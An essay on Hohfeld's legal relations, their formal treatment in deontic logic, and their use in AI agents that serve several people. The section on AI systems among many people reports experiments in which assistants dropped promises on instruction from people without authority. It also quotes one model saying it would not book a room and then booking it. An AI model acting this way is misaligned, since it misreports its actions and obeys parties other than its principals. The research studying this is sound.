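# Can legal theory give AI systems usable representations of rights and duties?

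## What did Hohfeld mean by rights and duties, and why might an AI system need them?

Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) was an American law professor who devised eight terms for the legal relations that can hold between two people. Legal theorists still usually start from his scheme when they explain what a right is, and since the 1960s logicians and computer scientists have tried to put it into a form that programs can use. This work has a new application now that AI systems book rooms, negotiate prices and make promises on people's behalf. Such a system deals with several parties at once, and what it may do for one often depends on what someone owes another.

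In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers and judges used the word "right" for four different things. The article became one of the most cited in law. According to Sichelman's annotated edition (2021), Hohfeld wrote it for students, but professors struggle with it too.

Hohfeld's treatment of Quinn v. Leathem, an Irish case appealed to the House of Lords, shows the problem his scheme addresses. Lord Lindley, one of the judges, started from the plaintiff's liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him, then called this liberty a right. Since rights come with duties, he concluded that everybody else had a general duty not to prevent the plaintiff from using it. But a freedom to trade does not put anyone under a duty to leave the trader alone. A rival who undercuts him and takes all his customers also stops him from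 dealing with them. Hohfeld thought that whether courts should impose some such duty was "ultimately a question of justice and policy", but Lindley had settled it by calling a liberty a right.

### Four pairs of positions

Hohfeld doubted that anyone could usefully define the basic legal relations, so he arranged them in pairs and explained them through examples. In the table, A and B are any two parties. Hohfeld called a liberty a "privilege".

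| A has | so B has (correlative) | and A lacks (opposite) | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| a claim-right | a duty | a no-claim | B must do something for A, or refrain from it |
| a liberty | a no-claim | a duty | A has no duty to B not to do the act |
| a power | a liability | a disability | A can change B's legal position by some act |
| an immunity | a disability | a liability | B cannot change A's legal position |

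Correlatives are the same relation described from each party's side, so neither can exist without the other. If a tenant has a claim-right that the landlord mend the roof, the landlord has a duty to the tenant to mend it. Opposites concern one person at a time, so having a no-claim means lacking the claim-right. We can therefore define six of Hohfeld's eight terms from the other two, the claim-right and the power, by using negation and switching between the parties' viewpoints.

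The "not" needs some care, especially from anyone who wants to program this. A liberty is the absence of a duty with the opposite content. A landowner's liberty to enter her field is the absence of a duty to stay out, and it leaves open whether she also has a duty to enter. (Hohfeld imagines an owner who has contracted to go onto his own land, and who therefore has both.) Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, writes the relations out with both parties named. With the terms used here, for parties x and y and an act F, two of his lines become:

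- Claim-right(x, y, F) if and only if Duty(y, x, F)
- Liberty(x, y, F) if and only if not Duty(x, y, not-F)

Without the inner "not", the second line would describe the liberty to stay out instead of the liberty to enter. Sergot also finds Hohfeld's own account too inexact to be a formal theory, which is why people who later tried to put it into logic had so much left to decide.

Most later writers gave up the word "privilege". Lima, Griffo and colleagues (2021), in *Casting the Light of the Theory of Opposition*, recount that the legal scholar Glanville Williams did so reluctantly, after many years of teaching in London, because of the common objection, "That is not a privilege, because everybody has it."

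### A landowner, a neighbour and a buyer

Suppose a woman owns a field called Whiteacre. She has a neighbour, and someone else wants to buy the field. The dealings among these three people involve all eight positions.

The owner has a claim-right that the neighbour stay off the field, and the neighbour has a duty to her to stay off. She also has a liberty, with respect to him, to walk across it whenever she likes. He has a corresponding no-claim, which means he has no ground for complaint when she does.

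Now the owner posts a letter offering the buyer the field for $10,000. The buyer can bind them both to a sale by accepting, so he has a power and she has a liability. "Liability" here means exposure to a change that someone else can make, and doesn't imply debt or fault. Hohfeld supposes that the land is worth $15,000 and values the buyer's position at about $5,000, although the buyer has not yet paid or promised anything. The owner can still end the buyer's power by withdrawing the offer before he accepts.

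The neighbour cannot sell Whiteacre, so he has a disability, and the owner has an immunity against him. A sheriff holding a court's writ to sell the field does have the power, and the owner has a liability towards him.

If the buyer accepts and the sale goes through, the neighbour's position changes too. He must still stay off the field, but he now owes this duty to the buyer, and he had no say in the change. The owner could also have changed the neighbour's position by inviting him in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry treats such an invitation as the exercise of a power, by which the owner waives her claim-right and so gives the neighbour a liberty to enter. The power to waive usually gets little attention when people talk about rights, but it may be the most important item on the list for an AI system that takes instructions from several people.

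Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026) explain in *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* how Hohfeld's scheme of pairs can include ownership, even though an owner seems to have rights against the whole world. Hohfeld treated ownership as a long series of similar relations, one between the owner and each other person. In an example they borrow, the owner of Blackacre has the identical claim-right against you, your mother and the Bishop of Ely. A program can store this as a list of relations, one for each party in its records.

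### Why a liberty needs two names

The jurist John Chipman Gray had written that he had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for. Hohfeld found two separate things in this right, a liberty to eat the salad and a claim-right that others not interfere. Either can exist without the other. Suppose the salad belongs to A, B, C and D, who tell X that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to let him. X then has the liberty but not the claim-right, so he wrongs none of them if he eats the salad, and A does not wrong him by holding the dish so firmly that he gets nothing.

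Hohfeld then changes the facts so that X owns the salad and has contracted with Y never to eat it, but has made no such contract with A, B, C or D. X no longer has a liberty to eat the salad as regards Y, but he still has one as regards the other four, so eating it would wrong only Y. X also keeps his claim-right that Y not eat it, so for the moment each owes the other a duty not to eat it.

The question "May X eat the salad?" has no complete answer until it specifies toward whom X would be free to eat it. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, concludes that a formula for a liberty must name both its holder and the person whose claim the holder is free from. She admits that this looks odd at first, because a liberty is the lack of a duty, and a lack does not seem to be directed at anyone.

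The everyday vocabulary of obligation, permission and prohibition doesn't specify who owes a duty to whom. Neither does the simplest form of deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies these notions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) entry, logicians usually start from obligation and define the other notions from it. An act is permissible if there is no obligation not to do it, prohibited if there is such an obligation, and optional if there is no obligation either way. So if you must return a friend's car by noon, keeping it past noon is prohibited. This is correct, but it doesn't identify the friend as the one person who can let you keep the car longer. Hohfeld's duty is an obligation that one party owes to another, and his liberty is a permission with respect to one particular party.

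### Lacking permission and lacking power

Markovich, following the logician David Makinson, distinguishes powers from permissions by what happens when they are missing. Someone who acts without permission has to expect a sanction, while someone who tries to act without the necessary power does not succeed in performing the act.

Suppose the owner of a field, Whiteacre, has contracted with her neighbour not to sell it to a particular buyer. She still has the power to sell it to him. If she does, the buyer gets the field, but the neighbour has a complaint against her because she had no liberty, as regards the neighbour, to make the sale. If the neighbour instead signs a deed purporting to sell the field, the buyer gets nothing, even if everyone sincerely believed the deed was valid, because the neighbour has no power to sell it.

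An exercise of legal power that is void in law can still have practical effects. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, points out that people may carry on as if it were valid. If an AI agent pays out money on a void instruction, the money has still moved and someone has to recover it.

Hohfeld's definition of a power is also wider than most people expect. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* notes that under this definition even a lawbreaker exercises a power, because breaking the law changes his legal position and that of the police. A designer who wants to record who may cancel an order has little use for such powers and needs the narrower sense, which covers acts such as selling, promising, appointing and waiving.

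### An AI system among many people

An instruction such as "respect people's rights" does not settle whose right is at stake, against whom it holds, or who may waive it. A recent experiment shows how much the last question can matter. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put six language models into scripted office chat channels. An assistant promises one member of the team, say Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Somebody later cancels the task. In Hohfeld's terms, Alice has a claim-right and the power to waive it. A colleague has a disability, meaning he lacks that power, unless Alice named him to decide or the operator's policy gives it to him.

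Without any stated policy, two of the larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when a colleague directly told them to. Forgetting explains only part of this, since the same models dropped just 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. The researchers then added one paragraph saying who may cancel a request and telling the assistant to check with the requester otherwise. Both models then mostly asked before dropping anything, and their overall accuracy rose from 35% to 63% and from 50% to 81%. The distinction between having and lacking a power therefore mattered, and an ordinary English paragraph supplied much of what these two models were missing. This is some evidence for Hohfeld's categories, but weaker evidence for writing them in logic.

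Alice's channel is a simple case. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an assistant with several users that must identify who sent each message, what that person wants and what limits apply. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that act for one person while talking to another whose interests may differ, as in a negotiation with a vendor. Such an agent must identify which of the two it should be loyal to, and it could not do so from a bare list of obligations.

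Hohfeld analysed the appointment of an agent as a grant of powers, in which the principal lets the agent bind him and takes on the matching liabilities. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, applies a similar idea, that the agent should take binding steps only within its authority and ask before going further. Hohfeld also distinguished physical ability, legal power and liberty, which are easy to confuse here. An agent whose login lets it place an order has the physical ability to place it, but it needs legal power for the order to bind the principal, and it needs the liberty to place the order to avoid breaching the principal's instructions. Ordinary access controls determine only what the agent is physically able to do.

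The scheme also helps specify who can demand an explanation afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats being answerable as a liability. Certain people hold a power to demand a justification, and using it creates an obligation to respond. In one example, an AI secretary mishandles a collaborator's confidential work, and the collaborator can require the secretary's principal to justify what happened.

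### Three forms and four tests

A designer can put relations like these into an AI system in three forms, including code for a reasoning program and text for a language model. In code, the promise to Alice might be Duty(assistant, Alice, book-room), together with rules for how duties begin and end, and the program would work out what follows. Anyone who reads the notation can inspect it, but somebody has to translate the promise into it first. In text, the promise might be a note in the model's instructions, like the policy paragraph in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. A note takes little work to write, and non-specialists can check it, but the designer has to test whether the model follows it.

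With labels, people instead mark many example conversations, perhaps as "cancelled by someone entitled to" and "cancelled by someone else", and developers train a model on the marks. The distinction is then in the model's numerical weights, where nobody can simply read it, and changing the rule may require more training.

The forms can also be combined, and none is best for every use. A representation in any form is usable if it passes four tests.

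1. It can state the relation. "It ought to be that the neighbour stays off the field" fails, because it omits the owner, to whom the neighbour owes this; logicians call the fault "loss of direction".
2. People or programs can obtain it reliably from a text. In Hungary, as Markovich and colleagues report, citizens have a "right to know" the assets of both members of parliament and local representatives, yet it is a claim-right to publication in one case and a power to demand it in the other, so an encoder who goes by the phrase will get one of them wrong.
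3. It supports correct inference. In standard deontic logic the obligation to return a friend's car entails an obligation to return it or sell it, and a careless program could tick that off by selling the car.
4. It changes what the system does. After the person to whom it had made the promise cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model in the office experiment, carried out the promised act anyway in 69% of runs, and one transcript has it replying "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" before it books the room.

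## Can Hohfeld's scheme be written as logic?

Most of Hohfeld's scheme can be written as logic. Logicians have had a notation for duties and liberties since the 1960s, and later versions also specify the other party to each duty or liberty. Powers are harder to write because a power lets someone change what people owe each other, and the usual logic of obligation has no symbol for a change in the rules.

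### "It ought to be" and "sees to it"

The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger started this work, and Lars Lindahl extended it. According to Lindahl (2006), Kanger combined an impersonal phrase, "it shall be the case that", with a phrase about someone's action, "x sees to it that". Each phrase becomes an operator, a symbol that turns one sentence into another.

O F means that it ought to be the case that F. P F, "it is permissible that F", is short for "not O not F". According to Sergot, Kanger and Lindahl assumed little more than this about O:

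- Logically equivalent sentences have the same status.
- It ought to be that A and B exactly when it ought to be that A and it ought to be that B.
- Nothing self-contradictory is obligatory.

It follows that whatever is obligatory is also permissible. If A were obligatory but not permissible, not-A would also be obligatory, and so would "A and not-A", a contradiction. For present purposes, these rules amount to standard deontic logic. The system has well-known paradoxes, but Sergot thinks its faults do little harm when people use it only to list positions.

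E(x, F) means that x sees to it that F. The main rule is that if x sees to it that F, then F is true. The operator therefore covers only successful action, and it leaves open how x brought F about and whether x meant to. If b has borrowed a library book and R means that the book is returned by the due date, b's obligation is written O E(b, R).

A "not" can apply to the action or to its result. Let F be "there is a fence between the two gardens". Then "not E(a, F)" means that a doesn't bring it about that there is a fence, while "E(a, not F)" means that a brings it about that there is none, perhaps by pulling one down. Everyday sentences about what someone "must not do to the fence" often leave unclear which is meant, and an encoder has to pick one meaning.

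The "sees to it" operator is also easy to misread. Lindahl gave the example of John, who has no say in the colour of his neighbour's house, and wrote that John may neither bring about nor prevent its being painted white. Sergot thinks this is probably wrong, because there are surely permissible situations in which John and the neighbour both help to make the house white. In this logic, if it is permissible that both of them bring it about, then it is permissible that John does. So P E(John, White) is true, but the formula doesn't mean "John may paint the house", because he may not do so on his own initiative.

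### Counting the positions

Kanger and Lindahl used the two operators to list every position a party could be in. Their counts are easy to check.

In Lindahl's version, one party, a, can bring about the fence, bring about its absence, or stay passive. Each of the three may be permissible or not, which makes eight combinations. One is impossible, because a has to do one of the three and the logic doesn't allow all of them to be forbidden, so seven positions remain. Kanger had only six, since he did not ask separately whether a may stay passive. His list therefore gives the same position to a householder who may build a fence, remove it or leave things alone, and a judge who may imprison a prisoner or see that he goes free, but must do one or the other.

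Two parties with seven possible positions each give 7 × 7 = 49 pairs, but some pairs are inconsistent. If a must see to it that there is a fence, b cannot be permitted to see to it that there is none, because some permissible situation would then contain both a fence and no fence. This duty on a rules out four of b's seven positions, and a duty on a to see to it that there is no fence also rules out four. Exchanging a and b gives eight more inconsistent pairs, for a total of 16, but this counts twice the two pairs in which the parties have opposite duties. Subtracting the 14 distinct pairs from 49 gives Lindahl's 35 types. For Kanger's six positions, the same reasoning removes 10 of 36 pairs and leaves his 26.

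These lists treat each party's position separately, so they cannot express a rule that requires one neighbour or the other to keep up the fence but doesn't specify which. To cover such rules, Lindahl considered what the two do together. Each can bring about the fence, bring about its absence, or be passive, which gives nine combinations. Two are impossible because the parties would bring about opposite results. At least one of the remaining seven must be permissible, so there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 types, one for each possible set of permissible combinations. Sergot also distinguishes whether there is a fence when both parties are passive, which increases the number of combinations from seven to eight and the number of types from 127 to 255.

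Every situation falls under exactly one entry in such a list, so a program can find the gaps in a set of rules by asking questions. Sergot reports a program that does this for a university car park and settled on one position after about two dozen questions. But the number of possible positions grows quickly. If the analysis also has to cover one party's control over another, such as a gatekeeper's over a banned driver, there are 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 positions for a single state of affairs. Sergot suspects that this is "a level of precision that is simply unusable in practice".

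### To whom is the duty owed?

Although these types are detailed, none of them identifies the person to whom a party owes something. In the Whiteacre example, let Off stand for neighbour n staying off the field. O E(n, Off) is true both before and after the owner sells the field. The formula therefore doesn't show that the neighbour must now ask the buyer, instead of the original owner, before he crosses.

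The logician David Makinson pointed out this loss of direction in 1986. Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh, whose argument Markovich recounts, restored the direction in 1995 by attaching two indices to O, one for the party who has the duty and one for the party to whom it is owed. In the arrow notation that Sergot uses, O(x→y) E(x, F) means that x has a duty to y to see to it that F. The sale now changes the formula from O(n→owner) E(n, Off) to O(n→buyer) E(n, Off). Herrestad and Krogh kept the plain O for cases in which it is uncertain whether the duty is owed to anyone.

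An index records who the other party is, but not what makes someone the other party. Sergot describes two common answers, that it is the person who benefits or the person who can make a claim, and thinks both notions are worth having. These can be different people. If a gardener promises a man that he will mow the man's mother's lawn, the mother benefits, but it is the son who can hold the gardener to the promise. A system that stores only "the affected person" would ask the mother, rather than the son, to release the gardener from it.

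### Markovich's system

Most writers after Herrestad and Krogh used the arrow only for duties, but Markovich's 2019 system puts both parties into all eight positions. Her *Rights and Punishment* borrows an example that shows why this matters. "Peter has a right to be in this house" can describe a tenant with a claim-right against his landlord, a citizen at liberty to enter a public building, a detective whose search warrant gives him a power, or a man who has chained himself to his own radiator and asserts an immunity from eviction. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Rights to Rights*, similarly declined to give a single account of x's right against y, since it may be any of several things or a bundle of them.

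Written with both parties in brackets, the holder of the position first, her equivalences put Hohfeld's pairs into symbols:

- Claim-right(y, x, F) if and only if O(x→y) E(x, F). The owner has a claim-right that the neighbour stay off exactly when he has a duty to her to stay off.
- Liberty(x, y, F) if and only if not O(x→y) not E(x, F). The owner is free, as regards the neighbour, to walk across the field exactly when she has no duty to him not to.
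- Power(x, y, G) if and only if Liability(y, x, G). The owner can change the neighbour's position by selling exactly when he is exposed to such a change.
- Immunity(y, x, G) if and only if not Power(x, y, G). The owner is immune from the neighbour's attempt to sell her field exactly when he has no power to sell it.

A program could reject some ill-formed entries before reasoning with them. For example, it could reject "the owner has a claim-right that she walk across the field", because Markovich holds that a claim-right to one's own act makes no sense.

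A power has to be described by naming both its holder and the person whose position it would change, because whether the power exists depends on both. People say that an American state has the power to summon jurors, but no American state can put jury duty on Markovich, who is Hungarian, and some citizens are exempt. For a position held against everyone, the system joins the separate relations with "and".

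### A duty defined by what follows its breach

So far the formulas show only that the positions come in pairs. Markovich also wants to describe what a duty does in a legal system. Makinson had suggested an informal test: x owes it to y that F if and only if, if F is not true, y has the power to start legal action against x. This sounds right because people often explain a legal duty by saying who could sue.

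Makinson's test is too broad, because almost anyone can sue. A passer-by with no interest in Whiteacre has the power to start an action against the neighbour for crossing it, so the passer-by would have a claim-right under the test, even though he will lose. Sergot suggests adding that y must have some expectation of success, but sees no clear way to define that. Markovich thinks that even the amended test would not explain what a claim-right is.

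The test also fails in the other direction, because infants have rights but lack the legal capacity to act on them. German law has separate words for the two capacities, *Rechtsfähigkeit* for having rights and *Handlungsfähigkeit* for changing them, and a definition of claim-rights in terms of powers would merge them. After a serious assault, the police investigate and a prosecutor brings charges without waiting for the victim, so the victim's claim-right cannot depend on a power to begin the case. This matters for any system that would infer from someone's silence that they have no claim-right.

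Markovich therefore replaces the power to sue with a new claim-right. Let j stand for the courts and C(F) for compensation for the failure to bring about F:

- O(x→y) E(x, F) if and only if, necessarily, if not E(x, F), then Claim-right(y, j, E(x, C(F))).

In words, x has a duty to y to see to it that F exactly when, as a matter of legal necessity, x's failure would give y a claim-right against the courts to have them make x compensate for it. The passer-by is no longer a problem because, although he can file his papers, the courts have no duty to him to order compensation.

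The word "necessarily" is needed because an ordinary logical conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the neighbour happens to paint his own gate green. Then "if he does not paint it green, the owner has a claim against the courts" is true simply because he did paint it, and he would count as having had a duty to do so. With "necessarily" in front, the conditional must also hold in situations where he does not paint the gate green, and it fails in those because the owner has no claim against the courts.

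Compensation is needed because a court can rarely enforce the original duty. A debtor who had to pay by Friday can no longer meet that duty on Monday, even if the court makes him pay the same sum. Markovich leaves the details of compensation for later work, so C(F) is only a label. She also reads "not E(x, F)" as a court's finding that x failed, not as the failure itself.

The claim against the courts is itself a claim-right, which seems to start a regress, because y might then need a further claim against the courts if the court does nothing. Markovich offers two ways to stop it. The logic can forbid putting j in the place of x, or it can follow the real system of appeals, in which a failure by one court gives y a claim against the next one up, ending with the highest court. Either way, the definition explains one claim-right by another. This is deliberate, given Hohfeld's doubts about defining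 these notions, but it means a program must already be able to represent claim-rights to use the definition.

Liberties raise a further problem. "x has no duty to y" now means that x could fail to do the act without y getting a claim against the courts. One possible case of this is enough, even if y would have the claim in almost every other case. Markovich accepts that this may be too weak and treats it as a drawback that comes with using legal necessity.

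### Rights that no court will enforce

On this definition, a right that no court enforces is not a legal right. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had mentioned cases that people call rights although nobody can enforce them. Markovich replies that the word "right" is a metaphor in such cases. A rule whose breach has no legal consequences, which Roman lawyers called a *lex imperfecta*, may put some moral pressure on the person it addresses, but it creates no legal duty. She appeals to the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, under which a society without any guarantee of rights has no constitution.

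This works well enough for a statute that merely urges people to be considerate, but it is less convincing for an old debt. In many countries, a creditor who waits too long can no longer get a court to order payment, yet a debtor who pays anyway cannot demand the money back as if he had never owed it. The law seems to treat the debt as still existing, and "metaphor" doesn't quite describe that.

On moral rights, Markovich's answer is simpler, because she is defining only legal rights. She grants that Hohfeld's scheme has uses in ethics and in the design of computer systems, and that hers is not the only valid approach to rights. That is a fair reply for a theory of law, but her definition leaves out much of what an AI assistant has to deal with. If an office assistant promises Alice it will book a room and then doesn't, no court will compensate her, but most people would still say it owed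 her the booking.

One possible solution is to replace the courts with another authority. Markovich suggests something similar for minor offences, where the police or another authority could take the role of j. A company could name a manager who has to deal with complaints about its assistant, and the formula would keep its structure. But Alice would then have a claim-right only in companies that had appointed such a manager.

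Other definitions don't require an enforcer. Makinson had a moral version of his test, in which y is "entitled to complain" if x fails. Lindahl proposed a still simpler definition, which Sergot considers promising: x owes it to y that F if and only if, necessarily, if F is not true, then x has wronged y. This covers Alice. With a few further assumptions, it also yields the sensible result that if x owes it to y to bring about F, then y owes it to x not to bring about the opposite. For instance, a creditor must not block the payment.

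Lindahl's definition has two drawbacks. It leaves "wronged" unexplained, so somebody has to tell the program which failures wrong whom, which is most of what we wanted to know. As Sergot formulates it, the definition also rules out owing F to one person and not-F to another, although people often make promises that conflict in this way. Lindahl's definition is the better fit for promises inside an office, but Markovich's gives a program more to work with for contracts and other legal claims, because the program can look up what the courts would do.

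### Selling the field

Markovich's description of a power has the same form as her description of a duty:

- Power(x, y, G) if and only if, necessarily, if E(x, G), then y has a certain duty, or lacks one, or has a certain power, or lacks one.

G has to be something that the law makes possible, such as a sale, a marriage or a will. Background statutes and contracts determine which duties and powers follow from G, and the formula doesn't specify them. In the Whiteacre example, the rules of property determine them. Let s be the seller, b the buyer and n the neighbour, and assume that the seller keeps no right of way.

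| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's duty to stay off | O(n→s) E(n, Off) | O(n→b) E(n, Off) |
| The seller's walking on the field, as regards the buyer | not O(s→b) not E(s, Walk) | O(s→b) not E(s, Walk) |
| Who can change the neighbour's position by selling | Power(s, n, Sale) | Power(b, n, Sale) |
| Who has a claim on the courts if the neighbour trespasses | Claim-right(s, j, E(n, C(Off))) | Claim-right(b, j, E(n, C(Off))) |

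Each column describes the law at one time well, but the formulas describe the change from one column to the other less well. A conditional is true whenever its second half is already true, so an act that leaves the neighbour's duties unchanged can count as exercising a power over him. Markovich concedes that her formula admits such "trivial" powers and does not fully capture how a power triggers a change.

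Her rule for "necessarily" adds to the difficulty. She uses the system S5, in which whatever is necessary in one possible situation is necessary in every situation connected with it. Since her definition equates a duty with a necessity, a duty that exists in one of these situations exists in all of them. The neighbour's duty to the buyer would then exist whether or not the seller sells, so the sale could not have created it.

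Her proposed semantics for powers offers a way round this. It borrows from public announcement logic, which studies how information changes when someone says something openly. When the seller makes the legal statement "I sell", one discards every situation in which she does not make it, then works out the neighbour's duties in those that remain. The change comes from replacing one model with another, which a programmer would call updating the database rather than drawing a conclusion from it. Markovich presents this only as a step towards a proper account. In *The Order of Physical Law*, Sichelman (2025) notes more generally that any change in the rules of standard deontic logic has to come from outside the system, and cites work by Dong and Roy from 2017 as an attempt to bring the mechanism inside.

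### Matrices and prisms

In *The Mathematical Structure of the Law* (2025), Sichelman also tries to replace the logic with arithmetic. A claim-right is the pair of numbers (1, 0), and a no-claim is (0, 1). A power is a matrix, a small table of numbers, that swaps the two entries when multiplied by the pair, and a disability is a matrix that leaves them unchanged. Before the sale, the seller's relation to the neighbour is (1, 0). Using her power to sell turns it into (0, 1), so she can no longer keep him off the property. A house guest has no power to sell, so if the guest signs a deed of sale instead, the seller's relation to the neighbour stays (1, 0).

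This is neat, and it focuses on the change, which Markovich's formulas handle poorly. Sichelman can also build all eight positions from one, by treating a claim-right as a power of the lowest order. He hopes the notation will let people measure properties of legal systems, such as their entropy, and he borrows from quantum mechanics for cases where the law has no settled answer.

But the matrix covers only part of the sale. It removes the seller's claim-right, and a separate swap has to give one to the buyer. That second swap changes a relation between the buyer and the neighbour, but the seller holds the power to make it. Sichelman mostly sets such cases aside for simplicity, though he notes that a third party can hold a power. Swapping twice also restores the original pair, so unless the program records that the seller's power ended with the sale, a second deed from her would give her back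 the right to keep the neighbour off.

Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *On the Interactional Meaning of Fundamental Legal Concepts*, model a sale of goods as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark what is currently the case and an event can happen only when the right tokens are in place. The seller's offer gives the buyer a power to accept. Acceptance creates a duty for the buyer to pay and a duty for the seller to deliver, and each party has a claim-right to the other's performance. If one party then fails to perform, the other gets a power to enforce. The diagram includes the order of events, which a table of formulas for "before" and "after" lacks. The diagram also shows that the seller needs the ability to deliver as well as the duty, and may acquire that ability only after the contract, as when a farmer sells next year's harvest.

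Sileno and colleagues use this model to redraw Hohfeld's two squares as prisms. The square of duties gains a corner because they separate a duty to act from a duty not to act, with liberty as the third possibility. Their liberty is the freedom either to act or not to act, which is narrower than Hohfeld's. An owner who has contracted to enter his own field still has Hohfeld's liberty to enter it. He lacks theirs because he may no longer stay away, so an encoder who mixed the two schemes would misrepresent his position.

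Their treatment of powers departs further from Hohfeld. They describe a liability as a duty to recognise someone's act and accept its legal consequences. They also add a position Hohfeld did not have, "negative liability", which is a duty to refuse that recognition. Their example is the Dutch declaration of independence of 1581, which withdrew recognition from the King of Spain and forbade others to recognise him. They treat immunity as the freedom to choose whether to recognise the act. This suits an ambassador, who may choose to take part in a transaction, but it describes the owner of Whiteacre poorly, because her neighbour's deed of sale is void whether or not she recognises it.

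The duty to recognise is still useful for software, because it applies to what a system has in its records as well as to what it does. Once the neighbour has notice of the sale, he has to treat the buyer as the owner. If the neighbour's AI agent kept asking the seller for permission to cross the field, it would breach this duty on the neighbour's behalf, even if he never set foot there.

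## What happens in the logic when duties are broken, conflict or have exceptions?

The formulas for rights and duties are useful only if one duty can follow logically from another, and it isn't obvious how it could. A valid inference takes us from true premises to a true conclusion, but a command such as "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false. This is Jørgensen's dilemma, which the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described in 1937. People clearly reason from commands. If someone tells John to take his coat and leave, he can work out that he has to leave, but it is hard to say what makes his reasoning correct.

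According to Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, the usual answer is to separate a command from a statement about it. "John ought to leave the room" is true if somebody with authority has ordered him to leave, and false otherwise, so ordinary logic can deal with that sentence. But standard deontic logic does not represent the orders themselves. It treats something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal situation, meaning one in which everything is as it should be. This causes problems mainly when somebody breaks a rule.

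### A cottage with a dog

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, discuss regulations that they had invented for a holiday cottage to test how logics cope with breaches. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adapts them into two rules:

1. There must be no fence and no dog.
2. If there is a dog, there must be a fence and a warning sign.

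Suppose there is a dog. Most people would say that the owner has broken the first rule and now needs a fence and a sign. Let f stand for a fence, d for a dog and w for a warning sign. The most literal translation into standard deontic logic is:

- O(not f and not d)
- if d, then O(f and w)
- d

The first line gives O(not f). The second and third lines together give O(f and w), and therefore O f. Combined, these give O(f and not f), but in this logic nothing self-contradictory is obligatory. The three lines are therefore inconsistent, and since anything follows from an inconsistency, a program could derive that the owner must repaint the roof. The problem arises because the logic combines "no fence", which is the duty for a cottage without a dog, with "a fence", which is the duty for a cottage with one.

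Someone encoding the rules could move the "if" inside the obligation, writing O(if d, then f and w). This removes the contradiction but makes the second rule redundant. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so O(not d) already entails "it ought to be that if there is a dog, then F" for any F, including "there is no sign". The presence of a dog also no longer produces a duty to put up a sign.

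Suppose a cottage must not have a dog, but must have a fence if it does. As *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains, a cottage with a dog is less than ideal even with a fence. Standard deontic logic sorts situations only into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot express that a dog with a fence is better than a dog without one.

Logicians call the duty to put up the sign a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises from the breach of another duty. Much of any contract or statute consists of such duties, including refunds, notices and fines. An AI system that acts for people needs them too, because it will sometimes fail. If an assistant fails to book Alice's room, it should tell her and look for another one. If its rules were written in standard deontic logic, it would derive either everything or nothing useful once the failure was recorded, which is when it most needs an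 instruction. One party's breach can also create a duty for someone else. For example, an official may have to fine people who disobey and must not fine those who obey.

Adding dates solves some of these cases, because a duty to book on Friday does not clash with a duty to apologise on Monday. But dates do not help with a well-known example from the philosopher James Forrester, in which a man ought not to kill, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. This is because the killing and the gentleness happen at the same moment, just as the dog and the fence are there together.

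### Ranking the bad situations

In the late 1960s, several logicians replaced the division of situations into ideal and non-ideal with a ranking. In their systems, O(B | A) means that B is true in the best of the situations where A is true. For the cottage, no dog and no fence ranks first, a dog with a fence and a sign ranks second, and a dog without them ranks last. The ban and the duty to put up a fence can now both be true because they refer to different sets of situations.

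The ranking handles the regulations well, but we can infer little from it about what this particular owner must do. We cannot infer an unconditional O(f and w) from O(f and w | d) and the fact that there is a dog. If we could, the original contradiction would return.

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example shows how reasoning about a broken duty can lead to a contradiction. A man ought to go to the aid of his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. His duty to go implies that he ought to tell them, but the fact that he isn't going implies that he ought not to. A logic that allows unrestricted reasoning from both duties and facts therefore gives him two opposite duties, so the ranking systems restrict the reasoning from facts. A program built this way could state what dog owners must do, but it would need something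 else to apply those duties to the facts about a particular owner and send a notice.

### Norms as pairs

*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) takes a different approach, which does not require commands to be true or false. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x) of a condition a and a conclusion x. The logic takes facts as input and outputs the duties that the norms attach to them. The cottage regulations become (always, no fence and no dog) and (dog, fence and sign).

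The pair itself is never true or false, but "the owner must put up a sign" is true if the sign is in the output. Several rules for deriving new pairs are available, and different versions of the logic use different selections:

- **Strengthening the input.** From (a, x), derive (b, x) whenever b implies a. A norm about dogs covers large dogs.
- **Weakening the output.** From (a, x), derive (a, y) whenever x implies y. A duty to have a fence and a sign includes a duty to have a sign.
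- **Conjunction.** From (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x and y).
- **Disjunction of inputs.** From (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a or b, x).
- **Cumulative transitivity.** From (a, x) and (a and x, y), derive (a, y).

Wiles programmed these rules but avoids disjunction in practice, because a merged norm no longer shows which condition produced the result. That information matters if someone later has to explain a decision.

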